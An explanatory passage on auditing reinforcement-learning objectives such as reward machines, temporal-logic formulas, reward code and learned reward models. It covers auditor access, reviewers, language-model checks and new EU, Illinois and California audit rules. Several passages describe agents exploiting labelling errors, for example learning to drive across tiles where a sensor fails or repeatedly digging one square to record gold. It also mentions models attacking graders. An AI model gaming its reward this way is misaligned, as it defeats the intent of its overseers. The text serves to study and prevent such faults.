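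Potential shaping can also change the objective, although it is meant to leave the best policies unchanged. Parac and colleagues give each state of a reward machine a potential equal to the number of states minus the number of moves needed to reach the accepting state. Without discounting, the shaping rewards for a run add up to the last state's potential minus the first state's. The agent can't gain shaping reward by looping through the same states, but the total still depends on where the run ends.

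In the parcel robot's machine, "carrying" has a potential of 2 and "done" has a potential of 3. The robot can't recover from "failed", so its distance from success is infinite, which Parac and colleagues replace with a large number in practice. Suppose that an engineer gives "failed" a potential of −100 and that the software stops counting when the run ends:

| How the run ends | Original reward | Shaping | Total |
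|---|---|---|---|
| done | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| failed | 0 | −102 | −102 |
| still carrying when time runs out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original rewards, even a 1 per cent chance of a dry delivery made an attempt worthwhile, but with shaping the chance has to exceed 98 per cent. The owner may well prefer the higher threshold, but nobody could learn of it from the formula or the original machine. Setting the potential to zero however a run ends would remove the effect, because every run would then receive the same −2.

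### Testing propositions one at a time

Advocates of logical objectives can argue that separating the formula from the labelling function makes auditing easier, because each proposition is a small yes-or-no classifier that an auditor can test separately. To test "delivered", the auditor only needs to know where the parcel is, not how much a delivery is worth. The parcel robot's reward code, by contrast, mixes detecting wet floors with penalising them, and a learned reward model may combine all detection and scoring in one network.

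This is an advantage, because an auditor who put the parcel in 20 places near the office and checked the label each time would have a good chance of finding the corridor fault. The test results could also be useful for other objectives, since Li and colleagues point out that a labelling function can in principle be reused in new environments and with new reward machines that have the same propositions. A new building would still need its own tests, because a detector that works on grey carpet may fail on polished stone.

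The results should give false positives and false negatives separately. The agent gains from a false "delivered" and from a missed "wet", so a single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most.

How far the argument goes depends partly on the number of propositions. Here is the share of twelve-step runs in which every label is correct, assuming that errors are independent:

| Propositions | 1% error per label | 0.1% error per label |
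|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 98% |
| 5 | 55% | 94% |
| 10 | 30% | 89% |
| 20 | 9% | 79% |

With two propositions, the auditor can test each one thoroughly and expect most runs to have no wrong labels. With 20, very few runs have none, even if each classifier is right 99 per cent of the time. The table exaggerates the harm in one respect, because not every wrong label affects the reward.

Real errors also cluster. If the moisture sensor fails only on one kind of tile, fewer runs will contain a mistake than the table suggests, but an agent can learn to drive across those tiles. Random tests could easily miss these errors, so the auditor should also check the trained agent's runs, starting with the steps where a label moved the machine into a new state.

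Testing propositions separately can miss errors that build up over time. In a kitchen task from the 2022 study, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't see which ones are. While the robot waits outside, the correct estimate that a given chore is done stays at one in three. Treating each step as independent raises that estimate to 98 per cent after ten steps, even though each label is as accurate as it can be.

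Li and colleagues trained a network to estimate the state of the reward machine directly from the agent's history. An agent using these estimates did about as well as one that knew the true state. But the network estimates progress through the whole task, so an auditor can no longer test it one proposition at a time. If a system also used the network's output to calculate rewards, the network would become part of the objective.

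Reward code can have the same split if a programmer puts the moisture test in its own function, `is_wet()`, and the penalties somewhere else. An auditor could then test that function as they would test a proposition. Logical objectives require this separation, at least in simple reward machines, whereas in code it is optional. Logic therefore has a smaller advantage over well-organised code than over a learned reward model.

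The auditor also needs a way to find out the right answer for each test. For "delivered", they can look in the office, and for "wet", they can touch the floor. In Li and colleagues' example of a self-driving car at a junction, the car has to determine the colour of the light, whether a pedestrian is crossing and what other drivers intend to do. The traffic signal's records could confirm the colour, and people watching a video could usually agree on whether a pedestrian was crossing. A driver's intention is harder to establish, because what the driver did next is only indirect evidence of it. Making intention a separate proposition gives the auditor a smaller model to test, but doesn't provide the correct answers.

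## Who can do the audit, and what access they need

To test a detector for "delivered", someone has to know where the parcel really is. The engineer who wrote the parcel robot's formula may never have seen the building, so an audit probably also needs the caretaker, who knows where the floors flood but may be unfamiliar with formulas. The developer has to give both of them more than the formula.

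### What the developer has to hand over

| Form of the objective | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Formula or automaton | The formula or automaton; the labelling function, with its thresholds and the versions of any models it calls; the translation settings, meaning reward amounts, discount factor, shaping and the rule for ending a run |
| Reward code | The program; every library, simulator, test suite and configuration file it uses; the discount factor and the rule for ending a run |
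| Learned reward model | The weights, or unlimited queries; the preference data and the instructions given to whoever supplied it; any rescaling of the scores; the discount factor and the rule for ending a run |

The dependencies of reward code are easy to forget. Suppose the parcel robot's program gets its moisture readings from a sensor library, and an update changes them from fractions to percentages. A dry cell that used to read 0.1 now reads 10. The program penalises any reading above 0.3, so it now penalises every cell the robot enters, wet or dry, and gives the robot no reason to avoid puddles. An auditor who compared the reward function with the approved version would find no difference, because only the library changed. The same update would break a labelling function that used the library.

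Whatever form the objective takes, the auditor also needs logs of the training runs. A useful log records the raw state or camera frame at each step, along with the labels and the reward. If the robot tips its parcel onto the corridor floor but the step is labelled "delivered" and given a reward of 1, the auditor can see the mistake in the camera frame. With only the labels, the auditor would see a successful delivery. Logs exist only once training has started, so they can't replace a review beforehand.

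### What an auditor can learn from queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and look at the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the system's internal workings, including its weights, and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding material, such as source code, training data and the developer's test results. The paper covers audits of whole AI systems, but the same levels apply to objectives.

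They argue that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to try, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss rare failures. Suppose a learned reward model gives an undeserved reward on one step in a million. An auditor who tries 10,000 random steps has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a step. An agent that takes ten million steps in training would come across about ten of them by accident, and could then learn to look for more.

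Casper and colleagues add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. For a simple reward machine, a limit on the number of states can make a guarantee possible. Suppose an auditor can feed labels to the parcel robot's machine, see the rewards and restart it, but can't see its table of moves. The developer proves that the machine has at most three states. By a standard result in automata theory, if two machines with at most n states each differ, they differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 steps, here five. With four possible labels per step, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 five-step sequences. If all of them give the rewards in the approved table, the auditor has proved that the machine is equivalent to the approved one. Without the limit on states, the machine might behave perfectly for a thousand steps and then start rewarding puddles.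 Developers can't offer such a small limit for a large neural network.

Access to a learned reward model's weights also lets the auditor calculate a gradient, which shows how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly. If the robot's state consists of 400 readings, the auditor would need 401 queries per state to get this information without the weights. With them, a single calculation gives all 400 values and takes about as much computation as a few queries. For the model trained on ceiling-camera videos, the gradient for moisture would be close to zero in every state. Gradients are less convenient for text, because a word can't change slightly. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

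*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply to Casper and colleagues by mathbabe, a practising auditor, argues that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and that the engineers who will fix it should find out where. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to look for repairable faults. The post also denies that black-box auditing is guesswork, because its author's company tests systems on all the historical data it can get, which shows how real people were treated. On this view, a system's underlying reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

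Mathbabe's approach works well for a system that has been making decisions about people for years. It works less well for an objective that no agent has trained on yet, because there is no history to examine and the owner wants to find faults before training starts. Training logs later supply a history, and the approach suits them well. Limiting the auditor to queries would also give up the main advantage of a logical objective, which is that a solver can check it, because the solver needs the formula itself.

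Query access is still useful to an auditor who can read everything. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. For example, the formula in a developer's documentation may differ from the one the training software uses. Running a few trajectories through the software and comparing the rewards with those the documented formula gives could reveal the difference.

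Developers worry that deeper access will leak trade secrets or the models themselves. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

- Technical: the auditor's analyses run on the developer's servers. In one version, the auditor first builds the tests on mock models and data, and then submits them to run on the real ones.
- Physical: the auditor works in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities.
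- Legal: confidentiality terms and independence rules like those in financial auditing.

A one-line formula hardly needs such protection, but a labelling function that calls a company's private vision model might. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because finding no faults after a week of queries is much weaker evidence than finding none after a week with the weights and the data.

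### Designers and formal-methods experts

Designers can explain which wet floors they had in mind, why the penalty is 1 and what they told the people who compared the video clips. Outsiders can't recover any of that from a formula or weights, and may have trouble even with well-commented code. But a designer who forgot the drive home when writing the objective will probably forget it again when reviewing it. Snook noticed the errors in his own Z specification only after his experiment was over.

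Designers also have a stake in the result. Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that developers ran most evaluations of proprietary and unreleased systems themselves and chose what to publish. A designer may therefore help most by writing a list of requirements before writing the objective, so that someone else can check the objective against it.

Formal-methods experts can turn that list into questions for a solver and check whether the training software treats runs as finite. In the STL experiments, familiarity with formal methods raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, so it makes sense to hire these experts to run the tools rather than to approve formulas by eye. They can also analyse short reward functions with an SMT solver. They can do much less with a learned reward model, so a statistician or machine-learning engineer is usually a better choice for auditing one.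 None of these specialists can say whether 0.3 is the right moisture threshold for a particular corridor.

### People who know the building, and people who look for loopholes

The caretaker can. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people familiar with the task would be more useful participants than the volunteers in their experiment.

Such people can help audit any form of objective without reading it, because they judge runs. For a formula, the caretaker could watch a video of a run and say whether it deserved its reward, which tests the labels as well as the logic. For reward code, the caretaker could rank several runs and an engineer could compare the ranking with the runs' reward totals. For a learned reward model, the caretaker could say which run in each counterfactual pair is better. If the first group of raters saw the floor only from the ceiling, the caretaker would need a closer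 view.

This method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the runs, and people who invent their own runs need software to check them. When Hurley and colleagues asked participants for trajectories that satisfied a specification but gave no feedback, 34 per cent of the trajectories broke it. In the group with feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 trajectories. The checks may also make the work less confusing or frustrating, since only one of the 14 people who reported either feeling was in the group that received feedback.

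Hurley and colleagues also propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. They reason that validation consists of finding edge cases, or runs that meet the requirement but violate the intention, and that these professions train people to find them. A contract lawyer might well ask what counts as "delivered" and whether the duty to stay dry ends at the door. A forensic accountant might notice that the reward code gives credit twice for the same parcel.

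The idea is plausible but untested. Lawyers are used to rules that people exploit, but an agent may find an exploit that no person would consider, such as digging the same square over and over to make its own software record that it has gold. Legal training also doesn't obviously help with keeping several overlapping time intervals in mind. A lawyer would have no wording to examine in a learned reward model, but could examine the written instructions to the raters.

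### Aids for readers

The cheapest aid is training aimed at known mistakes, such as the LTL tutor by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues. An organisation could also use trace questions like those in *Little Tricky Logic* as an entrance test. A candidate who gives U its weak reading shouldn't be approving objectives yet. Passing would show only that a candidate can judge whether a run satisfies a formula.

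Pictures may help too. *VISPEC* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) describes a tool for drawing requirements. The user picks an operator such as "always" or "at least once", sets the time limits and chooses a curve that stays above or below a threshold. The tool translates the drawing into metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals to the operators of LTL.

Hoxha and colleagues tested the tool on 20 students with little or no experience of writing requirements and ten industry engineers. After a 90-second tutorial, each person tried to express ten requirements for a car, such as keeping its speed below 160 for the first 40 seconds. Experts graded their formulas from 1 to 5. The students averaged 4.43 and the engineers 4.76.

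These are good results, but high averages can include faulty formulas, because a grade of 4 meant that the formula was wrong in a way that automated debugging tools could repair. No participants wrote formulas by hand for comparison or reviewed someone else's drawing. The time participants spent on a step was unrelated to whether they got it right, which Hoxha and colleagues take as a possible sign that participants didn't notice their mistakes.

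The task with the most errors required the car to exceed a speed of 80 at some point and then keep its engine speed above 4,000 for 30 seconds. Hoxha and colleagues concluded that their tutorial should explain the difference between "and" and "if ... then" more clearly. The difference matters for rewards because "If the robot reaches the address, it hands over the parcel" is true even if the robot never sets off.

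A drawing helps an auditor by showing thresholds. The number in "moisture always below 0.3" is on the page, where the caretaker can question it, and not in a separate labelling function. But the tool draws one example of a permitted curve, and a reviewer could easily forget that every other curve below the line is permitted too. The tool also has no template for "until", so an engineer could draw "F delivered and G (not wet)" but not the original parcel formula. Hoxha and colleagues found that each addition to the notation made it harder to use, so they kept to a few common types of requirement.

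Software could also choose which runs a reviewer sees. Hurley and colleagues suggest using an STL formula's robustness score to generate varied trajectories that only just satisfy the formula. For the parcel robot, these would be runs whose score is barely above zero, such as one that crosses a floor with a moisture reading of 0.29. The caretaker could check such a floor, and if there is a puddle on it, the threshold is too high. Nobody has tested whether this improves reviewers' accuracy.

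Borderline runs should be better at exposing a wrong threshold than a missing requirement. Under "(not wet) U delivered", moisture after delivery doesn't affect the score. A run can therefore end with a drive through a deep puddle and still satisfy the formula by a wide margin, so a search for narrow margins may miss it.

Translating formulas into English is the most obvious aid, but one of the least reliable. Hurley and colleagues deliberately left it out of their experiment because ordinary language encourages the shortcuts that Vinter and Loomes observed. For example, "The robot stays off wet floors until it delivers the parcel" is a fair translation of the parcel formula, but many people would think it allows the robot never to deliver. Printing a few example runs underneath, including one that fails because the robot never delivers, would make this kind of misreading less likely.

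### Language models as reviewers

A language model can do parts of several of these jobs, such as explaining a formula, writing queries for a solver, attacking a grader and editing inputs for a reward model. The evidence is strongest for attacks on code, like those by Zhong and colleagues and by Rajan, where software can often confirm the result. Models' judgements are less dependable. The two models that reviewed Rajan's suspicious patches disagreed about many of them. Both audits covered graders and test suites, so they don't show how often a model would notice a missing G or a misused "until" in a formula.

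An auditor should therefore ask the model for output that software can check. Suppose a model's explanation of "(not wet) U delivered" is "the robot must never enter a wet area". The auditor asks for a few runs that this explanation forbids, and the model produces one in which the robot delivers the parcel and then enters a puddle. Software checks this run against the formula and finds that the run satisfies it, so the explanation is wrong.

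Another check is a round trip, in which one model translates the formula into English, a second model translates the English back into LTL without access to the original, and a solver compares the two formulas. The wrong explanation above would probably come back as something like "F delivered and G (not wet)", and the solver would return the drive through the puddle. A successful round trip proves less, because "Stays off wet floors until it delivers" may come back as the original formula when both models use "until" in its technical sense, even though the human reader reads it in the weak sense.

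The model should supply an input and the reward it earns when the audit is of reward code, and a pair of inputs when it is of a learned reward model or a rubric judge. Casper and colleagues warn that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to reflect their actual reasoning. If a judge explains that it gave a high score because the robot stayed dry, the auditor should add a puddle to the run and see whether the score falls.

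Using one model for both labelling and auditing is risky because it may repeat its own mistakes. If it labels a wet grey floor as dry, it may make the same mistake when it reviews the label, so someone still has to look at the floor.

### Outside auditors and the law

Outside auditors can employ any of these people and systems, and they have less reason than a developer to approve a faulty objective. But they can examine only what the developer gives them. Casper and colleagues think developers have strong incentives to limit any access the law doesn't require, so the wording of the law matters.

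Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act requires the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems to state what the system "is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. Annex XI uses nearly the same phrase for general-purpose models, whose developers must give the documentation to the authorities on request. Annex XI also covers the origin and selection of training data, which arguably includes the comparisons used to train a reward model.

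Neither annex mentions reward functions, labelling functions or reward models by name. A developer might write that a robot "is designed to optimise for prompt delivery while avoiding wet areas". That describes the intention, and all four versions of the parcel objective would fit it, including the faulty ones. A regulator auditing the objective would have to ask for the material in the table at the start of this section.

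Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits from 1 January 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including reinforcement learning. A parcel robot would normally be far below that computing threshold.

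The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published procedures for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, mitigations and cybersecurity, but training objectives aren't among them. The audit could still cover an objective indirectly. If a developer promised in its framework to test graders for reward hacking before each training run, the auditor would have to check whether it had done so, but wouldn't necessarily have to repeat the tests or judge whether the graders rewarded the right behaviour.

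The Illinois General Assembly's access rules are fairly generous, requiring that auditors receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for their task. The auditors' report must describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, much as Casper and colleagues recommend. Auditors and developers may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. Developers may insist on review at their own premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions protect secrets, but they make it difficult for a second auditor to reproduce the first one's work.

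According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a California law enacted on 9 September 2026 requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would be expected to impair their independence.

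The summary lists no duty to examine training objectives. Whether someone reviewing a reward function would have to register depends on how the law defines a covered audit. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, presumably because their profession already regulates them. This exemption may bring accountants into AI auditing before anyone has tested whether they are good at finding faults in an objective.
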